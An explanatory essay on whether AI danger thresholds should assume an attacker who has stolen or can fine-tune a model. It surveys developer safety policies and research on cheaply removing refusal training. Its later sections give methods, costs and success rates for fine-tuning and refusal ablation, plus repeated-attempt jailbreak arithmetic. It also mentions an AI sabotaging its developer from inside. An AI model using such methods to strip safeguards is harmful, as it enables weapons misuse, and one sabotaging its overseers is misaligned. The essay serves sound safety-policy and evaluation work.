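# Should AI Danger Thresholds Assume an Attacker Who Has Stolen or Can Fine-Tune the Model?

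## Danger thresholds and the user they assume

A danger threshold is a level of capability above which a developer judges an AI model able to contribute to catastrophic harm unless further protections are in place. Developers worry mostly about biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI research that moves faster than anyone can manage. Companies began to publish such thresholds in late 2023. By December 2025, twelve had published safety policies for their most advanced models, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is the research organisation that first proposed policies of this kind.

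A danger threshold concerns what a model can help someone do, so safety testers have to decide who that someone is. They might assume an ordinary customer typing into a chat window, a criminal group that has copied the model onto its own computers, or somebody in between. These users can get different help from the same model, so the choice can decide whether it counts as dangerous. One of the most demanding choices is to assume an attacker who has stolen the model or can train it further. Developers face serious downsides whether or not they assume that attacker, because a model that could help a weapons maker might also speed up the research meant to keep AI under control.

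### The model and its safeguards

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable chips can run the model without the developer, and can also change the weights. Many leading developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so customers can send and receive text without getting the weights. Other developers publish their weights, and a model that anyone may download this way is called an open-weight model. A weight thief is an actor who has obtained a copy of a model's weights without permission.

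Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a comparatively small amount of data. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that it drafts in the firm's style. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the developer runs the training on its own machines, and the customer then uses the altered model without receiving the weights. This gives the customer more control over the model than an ordinary user has, but less than someone who has stolen the weights.

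Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse. After its main training, a model has no built-in reluctance to help with anything. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes the usual remedies in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). Developers write examples of good behaviour, including polite refusals to explain bomb-making, and train the model to imitate them. They also have people, or another AI system working from written principles, compare possible answers, and then reward the model for the preferred kind. The Forum concedes that these methods change the model's surface behaviour but leave the underlying capability alone. A model that declines to answer a question about a pathogen may still be able to answer it.

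A second set of safeguards operates outside the model. Separate programs, usually smaller AI models, screen incoming questions and outgoing answers and can block either. Monitoring systems look for suspicious patterns across an account's history, and human reviewers examine what the software flags. Identity checks can restrict the riskier functions to verified users. Customers therefore use a whole system, of which the model is one part. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* advises testing the model and the full system separately because they behave differently.

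The difference matters much more when someone else runs the weights. Filters, monitoring and identity checks run on the developer's computers, outside the model, so they immediately stop applying, and the developer has no account to suspend. A stolen copy will at first refuse whatever the original refused, because refusal training changes the weights themselves, but the thief can change them again. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that the release or unauthorised modification of weights may allow the removal of any safeguard "trained into or deployed with the model".

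If a developer kept dangerous material out of the training data, a thief can't recover that knowledge by removing the model's refusals and must teach the model what it lacks. A customer with fine-tuning access can also try to weaken the refusals, but only with data that the developer may inspect, and the finished model still runs behind the developer's filters.

### Two kinds of threshold

Companies use the word "threshold" for two different things, which the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). An *enabling capability threshold* is an ability that could enable extreme harm if the developer deployed the model without additional safeguards. An *acceptable training or deployment threshold* concerns the risk that remains once the safeguards are working, and it determines whether the developer may train the model further or release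 it. "Danger threshold" here means the first. A model that has crossed it may still be safe enough to use, but its developer must provide some safeguards.

Google first traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and identifies the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. That set defines a Critical Capability Level. Google's staff then assess a model's "inherent risk", which ignores mitigations. If the model has reached the level, they assess its "residual risk" with the mitigations in place, taking into account how well the safeguards hold up, how widely the company will offer the model, and what other public models can already do. The Forum calls this an "if-then" structure. It lets a developer delay heavy protections until they are necessary, while stating in advance when that will be.

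OpenAI applied such a rule in August 2026. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, even if no release is planned. In cybersecurity, one way a model can reach Critical is by being able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model. It strengthened the protection and encryption of the weights, isolated its testing environments, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new standard. No customer had used Astra at that point, but a model's weights can be stolen before release, which is why a threshold can bind a developer that has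 not released its model.

Both kinds of threshold also need a point of comparison. A developer can measure against the tools available at a fixed date. OpenAI's High level for biology, for example, refers to help beyond what a person could get from the tools of 2021. Or a developer can measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already make possible. The Forum warns that a fixed standard may hold back a careful developer while careless ones go ahead, and that a marginal standard can lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases, each tolerable alone, add up to a large one. The comparison also affects how much theft matters, because stealing a model gains an attacker little if an equally capable one is free to download.

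### Elicitation and the reference actor

Nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it has crossed a danger threshold, so evaluators have to test what it can do. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools or fine-tuning. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists some of the techniques: prompts that break a task into parts, access to the internet or a programming environment, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. The institute estimates that such techniques can improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. A model that seems harmless in a quick test may therefore be much more useful to someone who spends longer on elicitation.

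Refusals distort the measurement further, since a model that refuses a test question scores nothing on it even if it could answer correctly. Evaluators avoid this by testing a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse harmful requests. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum calls these "low-refusal models" and adds that developers may fine-tune them for the dangerous capability itself.

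Evaluators could always try another prompt, another tool or another month of fine-tuning, so they have to decide how much effort is enough. The Forum proposes matching the effort to what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve. These range from sophisticated groups able to strip out a model's restrictions to people who rely on well-known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering). OpenAI aims to approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could extract, and includes fine-tuning in its tests if it intends to release the weights. This assumed adversary is the reference actor, the person or group whose access, skill and budget evaluators assume when they decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

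The user that a danger threshold assumes can make a large difference. Suppose a developer has a test of 100 practical questions about handling a dangerous virus, and its experts judge that a model scoring at least 60 could get a novice past the hard steps.

| Assumed user | What this user can do | Score | Against a line of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Asks questions, with refusals and filters working | 5 | Below |
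| Persistent customer | Tries jailbreaks, a few of which succeed | 30 | Below |
| Weight thief with a small budget | Strips out refusals and runs the model without filters | 55 | Below |
| Weight thief with money and expertise | Also fine-tunes on virology and adds research tools | 70 | Above |

The same model falls below the threshold for three of these users and above it for the fourth. The two customers use the model with its safeguards, so their scores are relevant to the risk that remains after mitigation. The thieves use it without safeguards, so their scores are relevant to the danger threshold itself. The thieves' results also depend on their budgets, so an instruction to "assume theft" is incomplete unless it specifies the thief's budget.

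The two kinds of threshold are also the same for a thief, because no safeguards are left and risk after safeguards therefore equals risk before them. The only remaining protection is whatever made the weights hard to steal. Developers' policies therefore tie capability thresholds to levels of security for the weights, often using a scale devised by the research institute RAND.

The people who could steal a model may not be the ones who need its help. The user in OpenAI's High threshold for biology is a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and few novices can break into a well-guarded company. Google similarly argues in its framework that the low- and medium-resourced actors who would gain most from a model's help with biological weapons are unlikely to pose a serious theft threat. But a capable thief could sell or publish the weights, giving novices access to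 them. A usable description of the reference actor therefore has to cover both the theft and what happens to the stolen copy.

A thief also benefits from time, because elicitation methods keep improving after a model's release. A developer can update its own system in response to a new jailbreak, but it cannot update a stolen copy. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what later users may get out of a model. Google likewise says that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a capability than its own evaluators do, except in machine-learning research, where it expects no other group to try much harder than Google itself.

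Published policies vary in how they handle these assumptions. Anthropic, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, told its testers to treat weight theft as a possibility. Microsoft promises to scale its elicitation to the resources of the actors in its threat models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored this commitment at 75 per cent and called for more detail on what those resources are and how much computing power Microsoft's fine-tuning tests use. Without such figures, an outsider cannot tell which row of a table like the one above a company has in mind.

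### The floor and the ceiling

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. A growing part of the field hopes to hand much of this work to AI. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) imagines systems that propose ideas, criticise them, run the experiments and interpret the results. He argues that this is urgent because, if AI labour speeds up work on making models more capable while safety research still moves at a human pace, models' capabilities will probably outgrow developers' ability to control them unless developers hold back for a long time.

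Carlsmith looks for a "sweet spot", a range in which AI systems are capable enough to radically improve safety work but not yet able to disempower humanity, given the precautions around them. More generally, the usefulness floor is the lowest capability at which a model appreciably speeds up alignment research, and the usable ceiling is the highest capability at which people can build and use a model at an acceptable risk.

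The choice of reference actor affects the ceiling. Let R(c, a) be the risk from a model of capability c when the reference actor is a, and let r be the most risk that society will accept. The ceiling C(a) is then the largest c for which R(c, a) is no greater than r. A thief can do everything an equally skilled customer can, and more, so R(c, thief) is at least as large as R(c, customer) at every level of capability. C(thief) is therefore at most C(customer). The floor, F, doesn't change with the reference actor because it depends on how hard the research is.

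If the floor F lies below both ceilings, setting the threshold for a thief rules out some capability but still leaves useful models available. If F lies above both, no model is both useful and acceptably safe, whichever actor is assumed. The contested case is when F lies between the ceilings. If the floor is 60 on some scale, the customer's ceiling 80 and the thief's 50, the choice of actor alone determines whether anyone may use AI for alignment research. Taken literally, assuming a thief also means treating the theft as having already happened. A developer could instead weight the thief's risk by the chance of a theft, which would put the ceiling somewhere between 50 and 80.

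Carlsmith's own upper limit is based on what the AI might do, rather than what a criminal might do with it. But that limit depends on precautions such as monitoring, and Google points out that theft makes it more likely that someone will run a highly capable model without adequate control and oversight. Carlsmith acknowledges that there may be no sweet spot, or that developers may progress through it too quickly to benefit. Better precautions, including better protection of the weights, can widen the sweet spot.

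A single scale of capability is a simplification, as Carlsmith acknowledges, because models are better at some things than others. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* proposes using this unevenness to bring forward the point at which AI can fully automate safety work, relative to when more dangerous abilities arrive. A model strong in machine-learning research and weak in virology might clear the floor and stay under the ceiling for biological weapons. If someone steals the model, it will stay under that ceiling only if training it in virology is difficult or expensive.

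## The stolen-model assumption and the argument for it

Under the stolen-model assumption, evaluators judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold by supposing that an attacker has a copy of the weights, or can at least fine-tune the model. They count everything the attacker could get the model to do within a stated budget and time limit, and give no credit for refusals, filters or monitoring. A model with enough knowledge of virology to help a weapons maker is therefore above the threshold even if it refuses every question on the subject. So is a model that could be given that knowledge through further training within the budget and time limit.

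The mild version of the rule requires evaluators to test a helpful-only model with no filters around it. The strict version also requires them to fine-tune that model on the dangerous subject and connect it to the tools a determined thief would use. Evaluators can adopt either version without predicting that anyone will steal the model.

### Seven possible users

The budgets and times in this table are rough illustrations, because few developers publish figures.

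| Actor | Access | Budget and time | Safeguards still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Sends questions and receives answers | A subscription; minutes or hours | All |
| Jailbreaker | The same, but with prompts designed to trick the model | Up to thousands of dollars; until the developer fixes the weakness or closes the account | Monitoring and account bans, with some of the refusals and filters |
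| Fine-tuning customer | Trains the model through the developer's service without holding the weights | Hundreds to thousands of dollars; until the developer closes the account | Checks on training data, filters and monitoring; refusals may weaken |
| Criminal thief | Holds a copy of the weights | Thousands to millions of dollars; no deadline | None, after training away the refusals |
| State thief | Holds a copy, perhaps along with the developer's training methods | Tens of millions of dollars or more, plus its own experts and chips; no deadline | None, after training away the refusals |
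| Insider | Uses internal tools, and may be able to reach the weights or a helpful-only version | Little money, but the company's own computers; until colleagues notice | Internal logs and access controls, until the insider takes a copy out |
| Downloader of an open-weight model | Holds a copy with permission | Anything from a hobbyist's budget to a state's; no deadline | None, after training away the refusals |

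For an open-weight model, the assumption is true as soon as the weights are released. For a closed model, some thieves may have even less work to do than the table suggests, because a copy taken from before safety training would have no refusals to remove. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that a break-in could expose such weights, particularly at organisations that keep several versions of a model for research.

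### How Anthropic has worded the assumption

Anthropic (2023) built the assumption into version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first such policy published by any company. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections at higher levels. A model could reach the third level, ASL-3, by substantially increasing the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with what search engines and textbooks already allowed. Anthropic counted both what the model could do immediately and what it could do after extra post-training, if that cost less than 1 per cent of the total for training. Post-training here included fine-tuning, better prompts, tools, and software that helps a model work through a task in steps.

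Anthropic's stated reason was "the possibility of model theft and subsequent fine-tuning". It thought an attacker could almost certainly train away a model's refusals within the 1 per cent budget, so refusals were probably irrelevant to whether the model had reached ASL-3. Refusals mattered later, when Anthropic decided whether to release the model. Expert testers would then spend at least many dozens of hours per topic attacking the complete system, with its refusals and misuse detection working. Anthropic doubted that a model could pass this testing if customers had unmoderated fine-tuning access.

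The rule counts any capability an attacker could bring out for less than 1% of what the model cost to train. The imagined attacker's budget is therefore just under $1 million for a $100 million training run, $10 million for a $1 billion run, and $100 million for a $10 billion run. Such a small fraction can buy so much because the thief pays nothing towards the original training.

A fixed percentage lets outsiders who know roughly what a model cost work out the budget, and it allows for the fact that larger models cost more to fine-tune. But it ties the budget to the developer's spending, which has little to do with how much an attacker can spend. If better methods halved the cost of training the same model, the imagined attacker's budget would also halve, even though real attackers would have as much money as before. For a $10 billion training run, the assumed fine-tuning budget would be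 $100 million, even if the attacker were a criminal gang.

In October 2024, in version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic replaced the 1 per cent figure with a general requirement to match the efforts it expects of potential adversaries. The company explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. It also dropped a fixed safety buffer, which had set the alarm below the dangerous level of capability by the equivalent of a sixfold difference in training compute. The new requirement is closer to measuring what a thief could do, but it is harder for outsiders to check because Anthropic has to judge how much effort an adversary would make.

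Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2 (2025), gives testers the clearest instructions. They should "assume that jailbreaks and model weight theft are possibilities" and therefore test models without harmlessness training or other safety mechanisms that might hide a capability. At a minimum, they fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. They also consider what a realistic attacker could add through expert prompting, supporting software and further fine-tuning.

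Anthropic also left headroom for later improvements. Evaluators had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold even if a customer modified it through Anthropic's fine-tuning products, or if someone stole it in the months after testing and then improved it. The headroom covered only techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. Those limits fit a criminal thief fairly well but leave out a state with its own secret training methods. Anthropic admitted that it was very difficult to estimate these later improvements.

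Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, takes a different approach. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that particular actors will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. The actors grow more formidable as models become more capable:

- If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the argument should cover individuals and relatively small teams.
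- If it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, the argument should cover well-resourced teams. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities.
- If it could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, the argument should cover groups backed by the most powerful states, and malicious insiders with the highest levels of access.

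Under the 1 per cent rule, a thief who stole a model that cost $1 billion to train would have $10 million, about as much as the well-resourced team. But the team's money has to cover the whole weapons programme, so the team could spend only part of it on fine-tuning.

These are recommendations for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how Anthropic stopped presenting its most demanding measures as unilateral commitments in February 2026, on the grounds that it would fall behind if competitors did not match them. The 2023 and 2025 versions used the possibility of theft to decide how evaluators should test a model. The 2026 versions treat theft as one of the routes to catastrophe that a developer's argument has to rule out, either by showing that the model would be of little use to a thief or that a thief is unlikely to get it.

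### What other developers and the EU test

Developers commonly remove refusals before a test, but they disagree about whether to fine-tune a model for the dangerous capability itself. In the clauses METR has collected, OpenAI commits to testing a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software. It also fine-tunes models whose weights it will release, and it reassesses an existing model if it starts to offer fine-tuning for it. In effect, OpenAI tests its closed models against an attacker whose jailbreaks almost always work but who can't retrain the model.

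OpenAI's wording dates from 2025 and may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still using the framework in September, when Astra became the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*).

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* makes a similar distinction. Meta usually assesses a model before adding safety measures and assigns its risk level on that basis. If it is considering releasing the weights or offering a fine-tuning service, it also trains the model further in the dangerous field. When Meta tests the safeguards on a closed model, it considers attackers who can send prompts and try jailbreaks. For open weights or a fine-tuning service, it also considers attackers who can change the model's behaviour through more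 training.

OpenAI and Meta therefore start from the access they plan to give users, while Anthropic's 2025 policy started from what an attacker might obtain. The difference matters most for a closed model that is just below a threshold but would cross it if fine-tuned. OpenAI or Meta could place that model below the threshold, while a tester who assumed theft by a well-funded attacker would place it above.

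Meta does take theft into account at its highest risk level. A model reaches the critical level for chemical and biological weapons if it could contribute meaningfully to an attack even before full release, for example if its weights were removed from Meta's systems. Meta also considers how well it has protected a closed model when judging whether the safeguards are strong enough, so better security lowers the risk Meta assigns to the model.

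Some other texts call for fine-tuning whether or not the developer plans to release the weights. Microsoft's clause, in METR's collection, includes training a model to perform better at the capability being tested. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how signatories can comply with the EU AI Act, requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" and lists fine-tuning among the methods. This standard is no easier to meet when the expected attacker has few resources. Under version 3.0 of its framework, Google tries to equip a model with tools and other additions so that its tests also cover systems people will probably build from it. This wording leaves open whether a thief's version is probable enough to count.

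### Publishing results with and without safeguards

A developer could avoid choosing a single reference actor by publishing two results. Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI propose that companies report how a model performs before and after they add safeguards. The first result approximates the dangerous help a thief could get, and the second approximates what a customer could get. The difference between them is the safety gap.

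The authors argue that reporting only a model's dangerous abilities, or only how reliably it refuses, can mislead. If a model has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably, its developer may be able to offer it through a restricted service, but should not release the weights and needs strong protection against theft. If a model has no dangerous abilities but refuses poorly, it may be safe to release in any form, but the same safeguards would be inadequate for a more capable successor. If a model has dangerous abilities and refuses poorly, its developer should improve the safeguards before releasing it.

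They illustrated this with four models from 2024, using chemistry questions from a benchmark of weapons-relevant knowledge. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered about 70 to 75 per cent correctly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 55 per cent, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45 per cent. They then rewrote some of the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these, and the other three with 10 to 15 per cent. Judged by refusals alone, o1 looks as safe as Claude or Gemini, but a thief who removed its refusals would have one of the two most knowledgeable models of the four.

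The figures are better as an illustration than as a measurement of danger. The researchers had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they estimated knowledge with multiple-choice questions mild enough that the models almost never refused them. Answering such questions about chemistry is also much easier than making a weapon. The researchers offered danger thresholds of 60 and 80 per cent accuracy only as examples, and two of the four models cross the first while none crosses the second.

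One objection is that a developer needs only one good reason to consider a model safe. If it can show that the model has no dangerous abilities, it doesn't also need to show that the model refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that the second result helps people plan for later models and for the failure of safeguards. A more practical worry is that some developers would have to create a helpful-only version just for these tests, and that version would be worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can deal with this. They would also let companies give the details to government bodies in confidence and tell the public only whether a model had crossed a threshold.

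In early 2025, by their account, OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had published results only for versions that seldom refuse, and Google only for Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards. The second draft of the EU Code called for comparing the risk with and without safeguards. Even a full comparison might not satisfy someone who assumes a skilled thief, because a model that only stops refusing may be less capable than one an attacker has also trained for the task.

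### The argument in four premises

The case for judging a model as if an attacker had stolen it, or could fine-tune it, runs as follows:

1. The actors relevant to a harm may obtain the weights or fine-tuning access.
2. With that access, they can cheaply remove the safeguards.
3. They can also restore or raise the model's dangerous capability.
4. The harm is one that they could cause with the model's help.

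Therefore, evaluators should judge the danger threshold on the stripped and fine-tuned model.

All four premises have to be true of the same actor, or of people who pass the model to one another. For example, a state that needs no help with a known virus could steal a model and let novices use it.

The premises establish that something could happen, but the conclusion is about what evaluators should do, and connecting the two requires an estimate of expected harm. Let p be the chance that a relevant actor gets the model, q the chance that this actor then succeeds in removing its safeguards and improving it, and d the expected harm if the actor succeeds. The expected harm from theft and modification is then p × q × d. Evaluators who adopt the stolen-model assumption set both p and q to 1, which can greatly exaggerate the risk. If p is really 5 per cent and q is 80 per cent, their estimate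 is 25 times the true figure.

There is still a good reason to start with p at 1. The chance of theft depends on how well the developer protects the weights, and the danger threshold is supposed to determine how much protection they need. Suppose d is 1,000 deaths, q is 80 per cent, and society will accept at most 50 expected deaths. With ordinary security, p is 50 per cent and the expected toll is 400. With strong security, p falls to 5 per cent and the expected toll to 40, which is acceptable. A developer that counted its strong security when deciding whether the model was dangerous would conclude that it wasn't. It might then decide that it didn't need the strong security, and going back to ordinary security would raise the expected toll to 400 again.

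Google avoids this circularity by separating inherent from residual risk. The stolen-model assumption is therefore easier to defend as a test of whether a model needs protection than as a reason to forbid its use. But if no available security would bring p low enough, the classification can still prevent the model's use.

The first premise would fail if the developer offered fine-tuning only to vetted customers, or to no one, and guarded the weights well enough to stop every actor who would benefit from them. The premise could also matter less than it appears. When Anthropic explained a change to its security standard in 2025, it argued that its main weapons scenario involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request) than from theft. If so,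 evaluators should still test without refusals, but they would have less reason to fine-tune the model for weapons work, because a jailbreaker can't retrain it.

To refute the claim that safeguards are cheap to remove, a developer would need safeguards that survive further training, or that an attacker can remove only at great expense or by making the model much less useful. Anthropic predicted in 2023 that a thief could "almost certainly" train refusals away, and experiments can test that prediction. Even very durable refusals would help only if the developer also protected any copies of the model saved before safety training.

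The third premise depends on how much fine-tuning adds. Good prompts and tools may already bring out nearly everything a model can do. An attacker may also be unable to find suitable training data, or people who know how to use it, however much money they have. In either case, evaluators could stop at the stripped model, as OpenAI roughly does with models whose weights it doesn't release.

The last premise would fail if the weapon required laboratories, materials and practical skills that no model can supply, or if attackers could download an equally useful model for free. It would also fail if the harm could occur without a theft. Anthropic argued in 2025 that the danger from a model able to do an entry-level AI researcher's job came mainly from the AI itself, which might sabotage the company from inside. Meta expects chemical, biological and cyber catastrophes to come mostly from people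 misusing a released model, but thinks people could lose control of an AI about as easily when only its developer is using it. Testing what a criminal could do with a stripped copy reveals little about that danger, which depends on how the model behaves and how closely its developer watches it.

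## What it costs to remove refusals from a model one holds

A thief has to remove only one safeguard, the refusal training in the weights. Since 2023, researchers with a copy of a model's weights have repeatedly removed this training at a cost of zero to a few hundred dollars. Anthropic's prediction that a thief could "almost certainly" train refusals away has held up, at least for models whose weights outsiders can get.

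### Why a little training is enough

A model acquires most of its knowledge during its main training, from trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) of text. Safety training comes later and uses far less data. It makes some answers much less likely but leaves most of the knowledge behind them in place.

It takes few examples to undo a model's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained models on 10 to 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models then complied with many harmful requests that were not among the examples. Ten examples can't teach a model to write malware, so the models must already have had the ability. The researchers concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

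Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless. When the same team fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on a general-purpose set of instructions, the share of harmful test requests that received answers graded most harmful rose from 0.3 to 16 per cent.

Refusals also depend on a narrow part of a model's internal activity. When a model is about to refuse, this activity tends to shift in a similar way, even for very different requests. Someone with the weights can edit them to suppress that shift, which stops most refusals without further training. Researchers call this refusal ablation, and hobbyists call it "abliteration". A customer can't do it, because it requires direct access to the weights.

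### Prices from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues spent less than $0.20 fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's service. Training on ten examples raised the share of its answers graded most harmful from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. They also fine-tuned an open-weight model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Its share rose from 0.3 per cent to 50 per cent after ten examples and to 80 per cent after fifty.

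Removing refusals from larger models was not much harder. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, then the most capable open-weight model, on a single GPU for less than $200, including the cost of generating the training examples. The original model refused 744 of their 783 harmful requests (95 per cent), and the fine-tuned model refused 5 (0.6 per cent). The fine-tuned model also refused few requests to breach copyright, although the training examples had not covered copyright.

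*Badllama 3* (2024) put the computing cost at under $0.50 for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and under $2.50 for one with 70 billion. The smaller model took five minutes and the larger one 45, and newer training methods cut both times further. The smaller job could also run on a free online service in half an hour. The paper estimates that the processor time needed fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The drop from $200 the year before to $2.50 is partly because the earlier figure also paid for the data. The resulting changes to the model fit in a file of under 100 megabytes, so people without the money or skill to repeat the work can add them to their own copy.

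The newest results cover much larger models and a wider range of attacks. According to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, researchers in an April 2026 evaluation fine-tuned Kimi K2.5, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with less than $500 of computing. For any model that cost millions to train, that is far less than an attacker could have spent under Anthropic's old 1 per cent rule. OpenAI ran the same kind of test on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, and brought the model's refusals close to zero.

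Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *TamperBench*. They attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, with many variations of each. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly it met a harmful request, and they counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on a general knowledge test. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, and the ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90.

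Larger models were no more resistant to the attack in the team's preliminary tests. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion version, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller version.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) tests whether newer models resist refusal removal better than older ones, using five pairs of older and newer releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Removal became harder in some pairs and easier in others. Only the newer OLMo model showed an increase in resistance that clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs, and only against one type of attack. According to the paper, no single case should be given much weight, because the result can depend on the removal method, the effort allowed and how refusals are counted. Counting refusals by searching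 for stock phrases gave about the right total across models but was inaccurate for some individual models.

Anyone could download the models in these experiments, except GPT-3.5 Turbo, but a stolen model might be bigger and less familiar. Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 terabytes, so holding it in memory would take about twenty processors with 80 gigabytes each. Altering a model of that size would cost far more than $2.50, but anyone who intends to run it needs most of this hardware anyway.

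Some models have few refusals to remove. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were released, for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to the trade outlet Forkast, the model helped with exploits and offensive operations "without pushback".

Evaluators have good reason to assume that a thief will succeed in removing the refusals from a model with ordinary refusal training. In the estimate of expected harm, q was the chance that a thief both removes the refusals and improves the model. For these models, the chance of removal is close to 1, but how likely the thief is to improve the model needs separate evidence.

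### How much danger refusals conceal

Removing refusals from a model that has no dangerous knowledge achieves little. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) set out to measure what a thief would gain from models of very different sizes.

They tested ten models: five from the Llama-3 family (1 to 405 billion parameters) and five from the Qwen-2.5 family (0.5 to 72 billion). They removed refusals in two ways, by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and by refusal ablation. They also fine-tuned the models on harmless data to see what a well-meaning user might do by accident.

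Ideally, the researchers would have asked each model realistic questions about building weapons and had experts mark the answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself help a weapons maker. So they measured two things separately. For accuracy, they used WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves but call for knowledge close to what an attacker would need. For compliance, they wrote 1,111 openly dangerous requests and had another AI model judge whether each answer complied. They then multiplied the two results:

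effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is then the rise in this figure once the safeguards are gone.

In an invented example, a model answers 80 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5 per cent of the dangerous requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. If removing its refusals lowers its accuracy by two percentage points and raises its compliance to 95 per cent, the figure becomes 0.78 × 0.95 = 0.74. That is about 18 times as high, even though the model answers slightly fewer questions correctly. The safety gap, which is the difference between the two figures, is 0.70.

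In biology, accuracy rose with model size, from about 55 per cent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 per cent for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95 per cent. The original 70-billion-parameter Llama complied much more often than the other originals.

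The safety gap widened with size in both families. With refusals in place, most Llama models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, because the larger ones refused well enough to offset their greater knowledge. Without refusals, scores rose with knowledge. A tester who saw only the original versions could have judged the largest Llama about as harmless as the smallest.

The researchers could not run the standard procedure for the largest model on their eight high-end processors, so they fine-tuned a compressed version and did not try refusal ablation on it. They point out that two model families are too few to show that the gap always widens, and that none of the models had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning.

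### What the measure leaves out

Multiplying accuracy by compliance is a reasonable shortcut, but it treats a refusal as final. An attacker can simply ask again. Suppose that every attempt at a request has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting an answer. The invented model's score before any tampering then depends heavily on the attacker's patience:

| Attempts at each request | Chance of at least one answer | Accuracy of 0.80 × that chance |
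|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.32 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.51 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.74 |

After fifty attempts, the original model is as useful to this attacker as the altered one is after one. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a question once will probably refuse it again, so the true figures would be lower. The developer could also notice fifty attempts in a customer's account. Even so, a single-attempt score makes the original model look safer than it is and exaggerates the gap between the two.

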